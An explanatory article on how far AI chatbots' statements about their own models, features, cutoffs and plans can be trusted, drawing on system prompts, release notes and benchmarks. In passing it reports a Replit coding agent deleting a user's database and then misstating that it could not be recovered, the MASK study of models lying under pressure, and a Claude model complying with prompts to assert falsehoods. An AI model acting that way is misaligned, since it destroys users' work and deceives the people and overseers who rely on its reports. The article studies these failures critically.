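# Can AI chatbots be trusted about their own features and future plans?

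## What an assistant's statements about itself can rest on

An AI chatbot, or AI assistant, is a computer program that answers questions and carries out tasks in ordinary language. OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude are two widely used examples. People often ask an assistant questions about itself, such as which version it is, whether it can open a spreadsheet, what a subscription costs, or when the next version comes out. The answers are self-reports, a term that covers any statement an assistant makes about itself, its actions, or its maker's products.

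An assistant answers questions about itself the same way it answers questions about history or cooking, though its statements about itself read like testimony from somebody in a position to know. Those statements can be no better than the information behind them. That information can come from four sources: the text the company trained the assistant on, the instructions the company wrote for it, documents it looks up during the conversation, and whatever access it has to its own workings.

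### The parts of an assistant

An assistant is built around a model, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers that takes in text and predicts what comes next. The company sets those numbers by training the model on a very large body of writing. The model's knowledge cutoff is the date after which that writing contains little or nothing. Facts about the model and its maker may have left traces in the numbers, but the model cannot look facts up in them. It produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the surrounding software usually picks each token partly at random from the likely candidates.

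Everything else the model has to go on must reach it as input. This includes the user's messages and the system prompt, a text that the company or an outside developer places before the conversation to inform and instruct the model. Users normally don't see the system prompt, but Anthropic publishes some of its own. Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), dated 9 November, gives the model its name, lists the other current Claude models, and marks the point where its product knowledge ends. When asked about prices or message limits, the model is to say that it doesn't know and point to the support site. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, the company publishes only one version, used for some chats with web search turned off, and keeps the versions for other chats private.

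Tools let an assistant do things such as search the web, run a program or send an email. Anthropic's *How tool use works* explains that the model writes a structured request, other software carries out the operation, and the result is added to the conversation as text. The model receives a description of each tool and the result of each call, but not the code in between. Anthropic's *Define tools* explains that the company's software builds these descriptions into a system prompt, so they reach the model the same way as the company's other instructions. When an assistant uses a tool to look up a document and answers from it, engineers call this retrieval.

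A chatbot service may also use routing software, which sends a message to one of several models, sometimes without the user choosing it. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 in ChatGPT*, a help page for an earlier generation of models, called the default service "a single auto-switching system". Switching also happens at usage limits. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*, a subscriber on the Pro $200 plan who uses up the weekly allowance of GPT-6 Pro moves automatically to a GPT-5.6 model. The model that takes over cannot observe the switch. It can report one only if its input includes that information, which may be vague. For example, Anthropic's prompt for Opus 5 states that a user may have selected a different Claude model and been moved to Opus 5 because of a safety filter, but it does not identify which messages were rerouted.

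The outermost parts are the app and the account. The app has buttons, menus and notices, and the account has a plan, a region, a usage limit and often an employer's restrictions. In ChatGPT, the available models depend on the plan and on workspace settings an administrator may control. None of this reaches the model unless the software copies it into the input. For example, the product section of the Opus 5 prompt lists settings a person can switch on, such as web search and memory, but not which ones the current user has switched on.

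### Five kinds of self-report

Different facts would make different self-reports true, so a person would have to look in different places to check them. The examples in the table are invented.

| Kind of self-report | Example | What would make it true |
|---|---|---|
| Which model is answering | "I am Claude Opus 5." | The company's servers ran that model for this message |
| Present features and prices | "The Plus plan includes the High thinking level." | The company offers this today, on this plan and in this country |
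| What the assistant can do | "I can edit that spreadsheet." | An attempt in this conversation would succeed |
| What it has just done | "I have saved the file." | The file is there, and the saving happened as described |
| Future plans | "Video calls are coming in spring." | The company has such a plan, or, read as a forecast, the feature arrives in spring |

Anyone can check an assistant's features and prices against an official record. The record of which model is answering is on the company's servers, and the label in the app may be less specific. In ChatGPT's menu, "GPT-6" means GPT-6 Sol at most settings and GPT-6 Astra at the Pro setting, so the answer "GPT-6" can be true without telling the user which of the two models wrote it.

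What an assistant can do in a given conversation depends on the model's skill, the connected tools and the account's permissions. No document can establish this, and the sure way to find out is to try. An assistant's claim that it has finished an action needs to be checked against what actually happened, because the model has only the tool's returned result to go by, and a tool can return "done" when the job has failed.

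A company's plans for unreleased products and features are mostly private, and companies change them. An assistant can correctly repeat what its maker has announced, but no fact at the time of the answer can establish that the product will arrive.

### Not knowing, knowing something old, and holding back

A self-report can go wrong because the assistant lacks the information, has an outdated version of it, or withholds it. Here, "know" means only that the information is in the model's training or input and can shape the answer.

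An assistant that lacks information about itself does harm if it guesses, but not if it declines to answer. Anthropic instructs Opus 5 to decline to answer questions about message limits.

Outdated information is harder to notice because it was once correct. Anthropic dated its Opus 5 prompt 9 November 2026. Three days later, according to Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026), the company began to roll out Claude Meetings, which lets Claude join a Google Meet call and take notes. The prompt's product list does not include Claude Meetings, so a model working from that list alone could not confirm that the feature exists. Prices also go out of date. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) list the new Claude Fable 5.2 at $8 per million input tokens, down from $10 for Fable 5.1. Anyone who asked on 9 November what the newest Fable model cost, and got the previous day's answer, received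 a figure that was 25% too high.

An assistant withholds information about itself only if it has been instructed or trained to. In February 2025, the system prompt of Grok, the assistant from Elon Musk's company xAI, included an instruction never to display the prompt itself, according to The Decoder's *xAI alters Grok chatbot to shield Elon Musk from misinformation claims* (2025). Igor Babuschkin of xAI described the instruction as a precaution against the prompt's text slipping into ordinary answers. Whatever the motive, such an instruction makes it unclear whether an assistant that replies "I have no information about that" lacks the information or has been instructed to withhold it.

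### Hallucination and lying

In writing about AI, a hallucination is a false statement that a model produces fluently and without intent to deceive. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) reports that a widely used chatbot, when asked for the title of the doctoral dissertation of Adam Tauman Kalai, one of the researchers, gave three different titles, all wrong. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) made the difference between such errors and lies measurable. Under its definitions, a model lies when it states something different from what it believes and intends the receiver to believe the statement. It is merely inaccurate when its belief is itself false.

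Since nobody can look up a model's beliefs, Ren and colleagues inferred them from behaviour. They asked about a fact several times in neutral terms and credited the model with a belief only if the answers agreed. Then they asked about the same fact in a situation that rewarded a falsehood, such as drafting a press statement for an employer with something to hide, and compared the answers. They counted evasive replies separately from lies and left out deception by omission. One weakness is that they built intent into the situations instead of testing for it. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but less honest (−0.60). The models date from early 2025 or before, so the figures are weak evidence about current products, but they do show that more knowledgeable models are not necessarily more honest.

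The definition distinguishes between self-reports that look alike to a user. Suppose an assistant's maker has told it to deny that it has a system prompt. If it acknowledges the prompt under neutral questioning but denies it under the instruction, the denial is a lie by this definition. If it declines to discuss the prompt, it withholds information without lying. If it quotes last year's price because it has no newer one, it is inaccurate. A model may also have no belief to contradict. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* uses "confabulation" for answers that a model gives without enough knowledge to support them, and which may be inconsistent between attempts. The three dissertation titles fit that description.

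The programmer Simon Willison argues in *We need to tell people ChatGPT will lie to them* that the public needs a plain warning more than a correct term. That may be right for a warning label, but anyone deciding which self-reports to believe needs to distinguish mistakes from lies, because the remedies differ. Giving the model a current price list can correct a wrong price, but it won't stop the model from following an instruction to conceal information.

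### Counting the answers an assistant declines to give

An assistant that may say "I don't know" has more than one accuracy score. Suppose an assistant is asked 100 questions about product features. It answers 70, gets 56 of them right and declines the other 30. It is right in 80% of its answers (56 of 70) but on only 56% of all the questions. The first figure measures how far a user can trust the answers it gives, and the second measures how often it is useful.

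If the same assistant guessed at the 30 questions it had declined and got 6 right, its score over all questions would rise from 56% to 62%, but the share of its answers that are right would fall from 80% to 62%. A ranking that counts only correct answers would place it higher when it guesses. OpenAI found this pattern in two of its own models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions about the world in general.

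| | Right | Wrong | Declined | Right, of all questions | Right, of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented assistant, declining | 56 | 14 | 30 | 56% | 80% |
| Invented assistant, guessing | 62 | 38 | 0 | 62% | 62% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini on SimpleQA (%) | 22 | 26 | 52 | 22% | 46% |
| o4-mini on SimpleQA (%) | 24 | 75 | 1 | 24% | 24% |

The older o4-mini scores two points higher on the usual measure but gives almost three times as many wrong answers. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that such scoring helps hallucination persist, because companies select and tune their models by it. They propose penalizing wrong answers and stating the penalty in the question. If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses L points and declining to answer scores 0, then a model that is right with probability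 p scores p − (1 − p)L on average by answering, which is positive only when p exceeds L/(1 + L). With a penalty of 1, the model should answer when it is more than 50% likely to be right, and with a penalty of 3, when it is more than 75% likely. For the invented assistant, guessing lowers the average score once the penalty exceeds a quarter of a point.

The right penalty for a wrong answer depends on the use. A wrong answer about the name of a menu wastes a minute, while one about whether a plan includes a feature may cost the user a year's subscription. Without an agreed penalty, it is safest to report two numbers. *When Should LLMs Abstain?* (2026) pairs coverage, the share of questions the model answers, with risk, the error rate among those answers. The invented assistant has 70% coverage and 20% risk.

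### The argument against asking at all

In August 2025 the journalist Benj Edwards argued in Ars Technica that people should not ask chatbots about themselves. His article, *Why it's a mistake to ask chatbots about their mistakes*, discussed two incidents from that summer. A coding agent from the company Replit deleted a user's database and then wrongly said it could not be recovered, and Grok gave conflicting explanations for its brief suspension from the social network X. Edwards gave three main reasons for distrusting what chatbots say about themselves.

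One view is that a chatbot has no stable self to consult. On this view, when a user asks ChatGPT why it made an error, the model generates a plausible explanation from patterns in text, which includes many explanations of mistakes written by people. It does not remember the event or examine it. This matters most for questions about causes and past actions, and much less for a price, which a model can copy from its instructions.

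Edwards also pointed to random variation. A chatbot chooses its words partly by chance, so the same question can produce a different account each time. Seymour, Jenkins and colleagues (2026), in *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI*, watched 20 people use Microsoft's assistant Copilot and found that they commonly expected the same question to get the same answer later if the underlying sources had not changed. Variation can also help detect wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues had four leading models answer each SimpleQA question twice and decline whenever the two answers disagreed, which reduced the number of wrong answers in all four but also removed some right ones. This check can miss outdated facts, because a model may repeat them every time.

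His remaining reason is the software around the model. Even a model with perfect insight into itself would have no access to the routing, the filters or the other models that help produce what the user reads. The companies' own documentation supports this, though a company can tell the model about any of these layers, and Anthropic tells Opus 5 about some of them.

The three reasons therefore don't apply equally to every self-report. They are strongest where answering would require a model to observe itself or its surroundings, and weakest where the company has supplied a current fact in writing. "Don't ask" is good advice for a kind of question if the assistant seldom declines to answer and its answers are often wrong when checked against the record. Both rates have to be measured separately for each kind of question.

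## What the model learned about its own product in training

A company collects a model's training text before the model exists. It then trains the model, tests it, chooses a name and a price, writes the help pages and releases it. Most of what users ask about, such as subscription plans, limits and buttons in the app, is created after the company collects the text, so the text can't describe it.

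The training text does contain a lot about related subjects, such as the company's earlier models, its competitors' products and what chatbots in general can do. Anthropic describes the training data of Claude Fable 5 as a mix of public information from the internet, public and private datasets, and synthetic data. The public information includes reviews of last year's models, complaints about their limits and lists of their prices. When a user asks a model about its own product and the model has no other information, this is the closest material it has, so its most likely answer describes an earlier model.

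### What Claude Fable 5.1 could not have learned

Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1*, a specification page, gives June 2026 as the model's cutoff and 1 September 2026 as its release date. Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), which contains the prompt dated 1 September, puts the cutoff at the end of June. Two months is a short gap. Fable 5 came out on 9 June 2026 with data that ran only to January, according to Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?*

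A lot still changed in those two months. The table draws on Anthropic's release notes for developers and its release notes for users of its apps. Prices are per million tokens of input and of output.

| Date in 2026 | What changed |
|---|---|
| 1 July | Access to Claude Fable 5 returned after a suspension that began on 12 June |
| 7 July | Claude Cowork, until then a desktop product, started to reach the web and phones |
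| 10 July | Claude's memory changed from a daily summary to separate entries that Claude updates during conversations |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 launched at $5 and $25 |
| 5 August | Developers lost access to Claude Opus 4.1 |
| 10 August | Anthropic cancelled a rise in the price of Claude Sonnet 5 planned for 1 September |
| 25 August | Memory began to work across chat and Cowork |
| 1 September | Claude Fable 5.1 launched at $10 and $50 |

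A model that relied only on its training would get these wrong in different ways. It would have no information about Opus 5. The last news about Fable 5 before the cutoff was that Anthropic had suspended it, so in September the model might tell users that Fable 5 was unavailable, two months after it came back. Sonnet 5 launched on 30 June at an "introductory" price of $2 and $10, and the model might quote the price correctly but wrongly add that it was temporary. It might also describe the old memory feature as the current one.

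The system prompt supplies some of this missing information, including the name Opus 5, but it also goes out of date, as Opus 5's did.

### Stated and effective cutoffs

A model's stated cutoff is the date the company publishes. Its effective cutoff is when its usable knowledge ends, which can be earlier or later and can differ between subjects. In *Dated Data* (2024), Cheng and colleagues estimated effective cutoffs by giving models dated versions of the same documents and measuring perplexity, which is low when a model predicts the text well. They took the month with the lowest relative perplexity as the effective cutoff.

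The results often disagreed with the official dates. *LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025) summarizes the two causes that Cheng's group identified. Web crawls pick up a lot of outdated material, and the software that should remove duplicates misses some. A crawl from 2024 may therefore hold many copies of a 2021 page and few of its replacement. The same could easily happen with a price that dozens of review sites copied and never corrected.

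The lag also varies from fact to fact. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) tested OLMo 2, a family of models with openly published training data, on 18 recurring facts, each phrased three ways. Some answers matched the models' cutoff of about 2023, while others had been correct in an earlier year.

Cheng's method needs access to a model's probabilities, which rules out most commercial models. The later *FinCutBench* (Li, Wan and colleagues, 2026) instead used 200 multiple-choice questions for each month from January 2023 to September 2026, all about financial facts that became public that month. The measured boundary is the first month in which accuracy has dropped to the low level of later months. The table compares this boundary with the official dates and adds three Claude models that the study did not include.

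| Model | Released | Stated cutoff | Boundary measured by Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026 | 30 April 2026 | June 2026 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9 July 2026 | 16 February 2026 | June 2026 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 2 September 2026 | March 2026 (January 2025 for some subjects) | March 2026 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 7 October 2026 | June 2026 | June 2026 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15 October 2025 | February 2025 | February 2025 |
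| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1 September 2026 | June 2026 | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | 24 July 2026 | May 2026 | – |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 30 June 2026 | January 2026 | – |

The measured knowledge boundaries of the two OpenAI models fall two and four months after their stated cutoffs. The boundary for GPT-5.6 Sol is uncertain because it usually fell between March and June when Li and colleagues resampled their questions. The two dates match for the Google and Anthropic models, but this is only partly reassuring because the measured boundary is the month in which a model's knowledge has already run out. Claude Haiku 4.5 correctly answered 37% of the questions about January 2025 and 27% of those about February, its official cutoff month, when guessing would give 25%. Anthropic had trained it on data up to July 2025, so the five months of data after February added little that it could use on this test.

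The decline in Claude Haiku 5.5 began in October 2025, eight months before the official cutoff. This is probably because people keep writing about an event for years, so any collection of text contains relatively little about the last months it covers. If Fable 5.1 follows the same pattern, it may have learned little about even the June launches of Fable 5 and Sonnet 5.

A model's knowledge cutoff can also vary by subject. Meta's Llama 3.3 70B has a stated cutoff of December 2023. Pęzik and colleagues found drops in its performance on news questions at February and September 2023. *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that its accuracy on US economic data, share prices and interest-rate decisions fell to chance after mid-2021. A cutoff measured on news or finance therefore can't be assumed to apply to facts about an assistant's own features.

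Asking the model for its cutoff is no better. Pęzik and colleagues compared models' own answers with the dates their makers had published. Of the 23 models with a published date, 17 gave an earlier date and six gave the same one. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, released in August 2025 with a stated cutoff of July 2024, answered September 2021. That is the official cutoff of GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model that people wrote about a great deal. Pęzik and colleagues suggest very cautious training or poor self-assessment as explanations. Another possibility is that the model repeated training text about an older product.

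### How models treat later events

A model with no search tool and no instructions may decline to answer a question about something after its training cutoff. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) reports that the August 2024 version of GPT-4o gave its cutoff as October 2023, matching OpenAI's documentation, and denied knowledge of any events from November 2023 onward. The paper warns that a model's knowledge may extend a few months past its stated cutoff, so such a denial can be false.

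Newer models can say they don't know things they do know. Li and colleagues asked GPT-6 Astra 1,800 questions about January to September 2026, three times each, and let it choose "I don't know" only if it had too little information to pick an answer. It chose that option 96% of the time. When they removed the option, it got 54% of the same questions right, about twice what guessing would give. Qian and colleagues found a milder form of this in GPT-5, which claimed to know 38% of the facts in their test. On a subset that excluded easy guesses, it answered 76% correctly, and it was right about 61% of the facts it had said it did not know.

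Some models make the opposite error and claim more recent knowledge than they have. Llama 3.3 claimed to know financial facts from as late as early 2023, although its accuracy had fallen to chance for facts dated well over a year earlier. In the news test, gpt-oss-120b declined only 32% of questions about events after its measured cutoff, and Google's small Gemma 3 4B declined 13%. Their average scores on those questions were very low, so most of the answers they did give were wrong. Claude Sonnet 4, by contrast, declined 95% of such questions.

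A model may also deny that the event took place. Pęzik and colleagues give the example of a model that, when asked when the boxer George Foreman died, replies that he is still alive as of 2025. Foreman died in March 2025. The model answers as if the lack of a report in its training text were evidence that nothing happened.

Denying that a newer AI model exists would be the same mistake. A model with a cutoff of January 2026 and no other information has no way to distinguish a real product called "Claude Opus 5" from a name the user made up. It is reasonable to assume that newer models have appeared, since Anthropic alone launched four generally available ones between 9 June and 1 September 2026. None of these benchmarks reports how often models make this mistake. Anthropic instructs Fable 5.1 to neither confirm nor deny claims about later events that it can't check by searching.

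### Lines that companies teach a model about itself

After the first stage of training, the model can continue a document but does not behave like an assistant. In a second stage, called post-training, the company trains the model on a much smaller set of example conversations that show how an assistant should reply. The company then usually trains it further on pairs of answers in which human raters or another model rated one answer higher. Both steps let the company teach the model what to say about itself.

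*Who Put the I in AI?* (Šekrst, 2026) traced where such lines come from. This requires models whose developers publish intermediate versions and training text, so Šekrst used OLMo 2 and Pythia, which was trained on text from before chatbot transcripts were common. The study tested 66 saved versions of the two models from the first stage of training, and also followed OLMo 2 through three stages of post-training. A fixed set of 40 prompts, most of them about consciousness and inner life, produced about 90,000 continuations. Some prompts asked for the most likely next word. Others asked the same question plainly, inside a story, or after a statement that the model has no inner life.

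Šekrst also counted stock phrases in the training text. The table gives occurrences per billion tokens.

| Phrase | Pythia's first-stage text | Web text standing in for OLMo 2's | Example conversations | Preference pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "as an AI language model" | 0 | 0.28 | 2,664 | 4,907 |
| "I am an AI" | 0.25 | 0.69 | 508 | 758 |
| "I don't have access" | 72 | 100 | 729 | 1,489 |

OLMo 2 did not learn these lines in the first stage of training, though Šekrst had expected it to learn them from the newer web text, which contains chatbot transcripts. After four trillion tokens, the model still gave "feelings" a probability of 0.1% as the next word after "As an AI language model, I don't have". Training on example conversations totalling about 0.65 billion tokens raised this to 25%.

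The finished OLMo 2 assistant's answers depended heavily on the request. It said no in 23 of 25 attempts when asked plainly whether it was conscious, but yes in 19 of 25 when told to ignore its guidelines and answer plainly. When asked to write a diary entry as itself, it described a human day in 24 of 25 attempts, with walks by a river and jogs in the park. When asked for a diary by a fictional AI, it included AI content in 12 of 25 entries. Removing the hidden formatting that marks whose turn it is to speak reduced the share of continuations in which the model referred to itself as an AI from 34% to 5%.

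### Genre or report?

Šekrst argues that a statement about oneself is evidence only if it refers to the speaker and was caused partly by the state it describes. A recording of someone saying "it is raining" is not evidence about today's weather. The diary entries look like human diaries because the training text is full of them. Most readers will accept that explanation, and Šekrst argues that they must then accept it for "As an AI language model, I do not possess consciousness" too, because assistant transcripts read that way. On this view, both reproduce a genre, so the trained denial is no better evidence than the trained claim.

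The counts are strong evidence of where the wording came from. The diary test is weaker evidence, because a program has no day to describe. Asking for its diary is asking for fiction, which shows little about how the model handles a factual question. A fairer comparison is between the plain question and the same question after a contrary statement, where the share of denials rose from 59% to 92%. The models are also tiny by current standards, with at most 1.4 billion parameters, or adjustable numbers. Šekrst acknowledges that a leading commercial assistant might write its diary as an AI without prompting.

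The tests of knowledge claims provide a check on much larger models. GPT-6 Astra was more accurate when it claimed to know an answer, which would not be the case if "I know this" were only a manner of speaking. It gave an answer instead of "I don't know" in fewer than 200 of 5,400 attempts and was right in 98% of those, compared with 54% when it had to answer everything. Its willingness to answer was therefore connected to what it knew, although it may have been responding to how easy a question looked rather than to any internal signal. Its "I don't know" fits the genre account much better, as does a result for GPT-5. When Qian and colleagues told GPT-5 to answer as if on a date before the event, its claims of prior knowledge fell from 39% to 1%, while its accuracy hardly changed.

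Šekrst also cites an experiment in which Lindsey (2025) planted a concept in a Claude model's internal activity. The model reported the concept about 20% of the time, so some self-reports do depend on an internal state, but not reliably.

A model can repeat a line about its product only because assistants in its training text talk that way, and the line can still be true. If it learned its maker's name from example conversations, it will answer correctly as long as the company wrote the name correctly, without needing to examine its own inner state. Learned answers become wrong when the facts change. A company's name seldom changes, but its products change every few weeks, so "I don't have access" is a risky phrase to teach. The phrase is seven to ten times as common in OLMo 2's example conversations as in the web text, and an assistant that has learned it as a habit could repeat it after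 its maker has added the tool the user is asking about.

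## What the company writes into the assistant's instructions

A company cannot retrain its model for every product launch, but it can rewrite the system prompt at any time. Anthropic puts a section about its own products near the top of Claude's prompt. In a chat without web search, a correct answer about the latest Claude models most likely comes from that section.

Anthropic began publishing these prompts in August 2024, starting with three models. Willison (2024), in *Anthropic Release Notes*, compared them to documentation that AI companies had never thought to provide. The prompts apply to Claude's website and apps. Anthropic does not apply its prompt updates to the API, the interface developers use to connect their own products to Claude. In another company's app, the same model has only its training and any instructions that company has written.

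### The product section, part by part

The Opus 5 prompt of 9 November 2026 starts with the model's name and a short description, "a powerful model for complex challenges". It then lists the ways people can use Claude, including a voice mode that also works in cars through Apple CarPlay. After that, it lists the current models with the exact identifiers developers use in their code, such as "claude-opus-5-5".

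Anthropic also explains its Mythos tier, which sits above Opus. Claude Mythos 5.2 and Claude Fable 5.2 are the same underlying model, but Fable has extra safety measures for biology and cybersecurity. Two notices cover events that could confuse users. Two models were suspended in June 2026, and some messages are redirected to Opus 5.

The list of products describes each one in a phrase or a sentence. It includes Claude Code for programmers, Claude Cowork for other office work, Claude Tag for the messaging service Slack, Claude Design, and versions of Claude that work inside Chrome, Excel, PowerPoint and Google's office apps. It gives no prices, plans or instructions for use.

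After the list, Anthropic writes that Claude's product knowledge "ends here". Anthropic tells Claude to assume that details may have changed and to send people to the website for anything the list leaves out. Account questions go to the support site, and developers' questions go to the developer documentation.

The section ends with settings that Claude may recommend: web search, deep research, running code and creating files, Artifacts (documents and small programs that open beside the chat), searching past chats, and memory. Users can also save preferences and choose a writing style.

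Anthropic ends the prompt by telling Opus 5 that its knowledge is reliable only through May 2026 and that it should answer as a well-informed person from that month would. Without this line, the model would have to guess its own cutoff, which models do badly. The software also inserts the current date, so the model can work out how much time has passed since its cutoff.

The assistant cannot work out how old its product list is. The date "9 November 2026" is a heading on Anthropic's web page, and the published prompt does not include the date it was last edited. The latest date in the product section is 1 July, from the notice about the suspension. The assistant could tell that Anthropic wrote the list after that day, but not whether the list was a day old or four months old. Adding the date of the last edit to the prompt would fix this.

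### September and November compared

Anthropic released Fable 5.1 with a prompt dated 1 September 2026. The table compares the product information in that prompt with the product information in the Opus 5 prompt of 9 November.

| | Fable 5.1 prompt, 1 September | Opus 5 prompt, 9 November | Launch of the newer model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest Fable | Fable 5.1 | Fable 5.2 | 9 November |
| Latest Opus | Opus 5 | Opus 5.5 | 22 September |
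| Latest Sonnet | Sonnet 5 | Sonnet 5.5 | 28 September |
| Latest Haiku | Haiku 4.5 | Haiku 5.5 | 7 October |
| Voice mode | Not mentioned | Described | – |
| Claude for Google Workspace | Not mentioned | Listed | – |
| Claude Design | Not mentioned | Listed | – |
| June suspension | Not mentioned | Described | – |
| Knowledge cutoff | End of June 2026 | End of May 2026 | – |

Within ten weeks, Anthropic replaced all four of the models it had listed as most recent in September. An assistant that still had the September text on 9 November would give four outdated names when asked for the newest Claude models. It would also describe Fable 5.1 as the most advanced Claude model available to the public, which stopped being true that day.

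A developer who asked for the identifier of the latest Opus model would get "claude-opus-5". The identifier works, so no error message would reveal the mistake, but the developer would pay 25% more per token than for Opus 5.5, which costs $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens.

How the user phrases the question also matters. If someone asked "Is there a Claude Haiku 5.5?", the cutoff rule would apply, and the model should neither confirm nor deny it. If they asked "What is the latest Haiku?", the model's instructions would contain an answer, and it would probably give it. The September prompt also has a rule, absent from the November one, that the model should say it doesn't know when it has no real basis for a name or figure. This rule would not prevent the error, because the outdated list looks like a real basis.

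The list of settings has stayed accurate longer than the model names and superlatives because its entries are short and general. Anthropic lists the same six features that users can turn on or off in both prompts, and listed them in the Haiku 4.5 prompt of January 2026. Anthropic rebuilt the memory feature in July, but the entry "memory" remained correct because the list does not explain how the feature works.

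### How long the lists stay correct

Real prompts also become outdated, as in the September example. The next table shows, for seven versions of Claude's prompts that Anthropic published in 2026, the first launch that made each version's list of recent models incomplete. The launch dates come from Anthropic's release notes.

| Prompt version | First launch missing from its list | Days the list stayed correct |
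|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5, 18 January | Opus 4.6, 5 February | 18 |
| Opus 4.8, 28 May | Fable 5, 9 June | 12 |
| Fable 5, 9 June | Sonnet 5, 30 June | 21 |
| Opus 5, 24 July | Fable 5.1, 1 September | 39 |
| Fable 5.1, 1 September | Opus 5.5, 22 September | 21 |
| Haiku 4.5, 7 October | Fable 5.2, 9 November | 33 |
| Opus 5, 30 October | Fable 5.2, 9 November | 10 |

No list stayed correct for six weeks, so their accuracy depends on how soon Anthropic revises them. Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 4.7* (2026) shows that the company updated the prompts, including those of older models, on 9 November, the day Fable 5.2 came out.

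Other revisions took much longer. Anthropic's *Claude Haiku 4.5 system prompts* (2026) contains no new version between 18 January and 7 October. For most of that time, the published text named Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 as the most recent Claude models, although Anthropic released ten newer models to the public between those dates. All four models on Opus 5's July list also had successors by 7 October, but Anthropic did not publish a new list for Opus 5 until 30 October. For about three weeks, the small, year-old Haiku 4.5 therefore had a more current list than the much more capable Opus 5. These dates cover only published versions, and Anthropic may have updated unpublished ones sooner.

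Superlatives can go out of date even faster. The 28 May version of Anthropic's *Системные подсказки Claude Opus 4.8* (2026) calls Opus 4.8 the newest Claude model and the most advanced one available to the public. Fable 5 made both claims false twelve days later. When Anthropic suspended Fable 5 on 12 June, Opus 4.8 arguably became the most advanced public model again, until Fable 5 returned on 1 July. A model repeating that claim from an unchanged prompt would have been right or wrong depending on the date.

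A newly edited prompt can still contain outdated information. The Opus 5 prompt of 9 November describes Claude Cowork as a desktop app, although Anthropic had started bringing it to the web and phones in July and to ordinary conversations in September. The prompt also omits Claude Duet, an app that Anthropic had released as a preview to some subscribers on 21 October. Anthropic listed Claude Design in the Opus 5 prompt but not in the Haiku 4.5 prompt of the same date, so the two models could answer a question about it differently in the same app.

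### "There are no other Anthropic products"

The way a product list ends affects how the model treats products that aren't on it. In October and November 2025, Anthropic ended the list for Haiku 4.5 with "There are no other Anthropic products." Anthropic was telling the model to treat any product missing from the list as one that did not exist.

The sentence was wrong from the start. The prompt of 15 October 2025 listed Claude's website and apps, the API and Claude Code. On the same day, Anthropic's release notes announced that Claude in Chrome, a browser extension, would use Haiku 4.5 by default. A model that followed its instructions could have denied that the extension existed, even though the extension was using that model.

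Anthropic added the extension to the list in November but kept the sentence, which became false again when Claude Cowork launched on 12 January 2026. Six days later, the company replaced it with text saying that the model had no other details and that products might have changed since the last edit. Under both that text and the current wording, which says that product knowledge "ends here", the model should answer "I don't know" instead of "no" when asked about a product missing from the list. This makes the omissions much less harmful, although the list is no more complete.

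### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Three days later it suspended both for all users because the US Department of Commerce had imposed export controls on them. Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5 access*, attributes the controls to national security concerns about the models' cybersecurity safeguards. The department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day.

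Opus 5 could not have learned any of this in training, because its reliable knowledge ends in May, before the two models came out. Without further information, it would have had to treat a question about the suspension as a claim it could not verify. It might also have denied the event, as models sometimes do with news missing from their training data. A denial would have looked especially bad here because users could have taken it for a cover-up by the company involved.

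Anthropic therefore included a short account of the suspension in the first Opus 5 prompt, dated 24 July. The account gives the four dates and a link to the company's statement. Anthropic instructs the model to confirm the events "accurately and matter-of-factly", not to deny that the suspension happened, and not to share opinions on the export controls. It also instructs the model to look for newer information if it can search. Willison (2026) quoted the notice in August and said it was meant to prevent incorrect answers about the export controls.

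The notice is accurate as far as outside reports can confirm. Bove (2026) confirms in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that Anthropic restored global access to Fable 5. But the notice simplifies what happened. According to Mitchell, a group of US organizations had regained access to Mythos 5 before 1 July under a separate government approval.

Anthropic did not give the notice to every model at once. Haiku 4.5, whose knowledge ends in January 2025, received it only on 7 October. The Fable 5.1 prompt of 1 September does not contain it, although that model may have needed it more than most because its training data ended after the suspension but before access returned. The page for Fable 5 has only one version, dated the day of its launch, so the model's published instructions did not mention its suspension when it came back in July.

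Drew Breunig, who compares successive system prompts, calls late corrections of this kind "hot fixes", a programmer's term. His example in *What We Can Learn from Claude's Fable 5.1 System Prompt* (2026) is a rule against overusing the word "honestly", a habit he suggests was hard to remove by training or came up too late. A hot fix for a fact works well when Anthropic has foreseen the question, but it does not help with events that nobody at the company thought to include.

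Anthropic wrote the notice's account of its own dispute with the government, and the model repeats that account. Such an answer deserves about as much weight as a statement from the company's press office. It is probably right about dates, but it comes from an interested party. A model may also follow a prompt that is untrue. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1, which has the same underlying model as Fable 5.1, complied more often than other recent Claude models with system prompts that asked it, in some circumstances, to assert things it knew to be false.

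### Instructions that conflict

Some of Anthropic's instructions are hard to follow together. In the November prompt for Opus 5, Anthropic tells Claude that it can search a documentation page for more information about Claude Tag, then immediately tells it that it has no access to documentation. Web search is off in the chats that use this version, so the model presumably cannot open the page.

A likely explanation is that Anthropic uses the same paragraph in several versions of the prompt, including some for chats with search. But a model that took the sentence literally could offer to look something up and then be unable to do it. The suspension notice avoids this problem because it tells Claude to check for newer information "when it can search".

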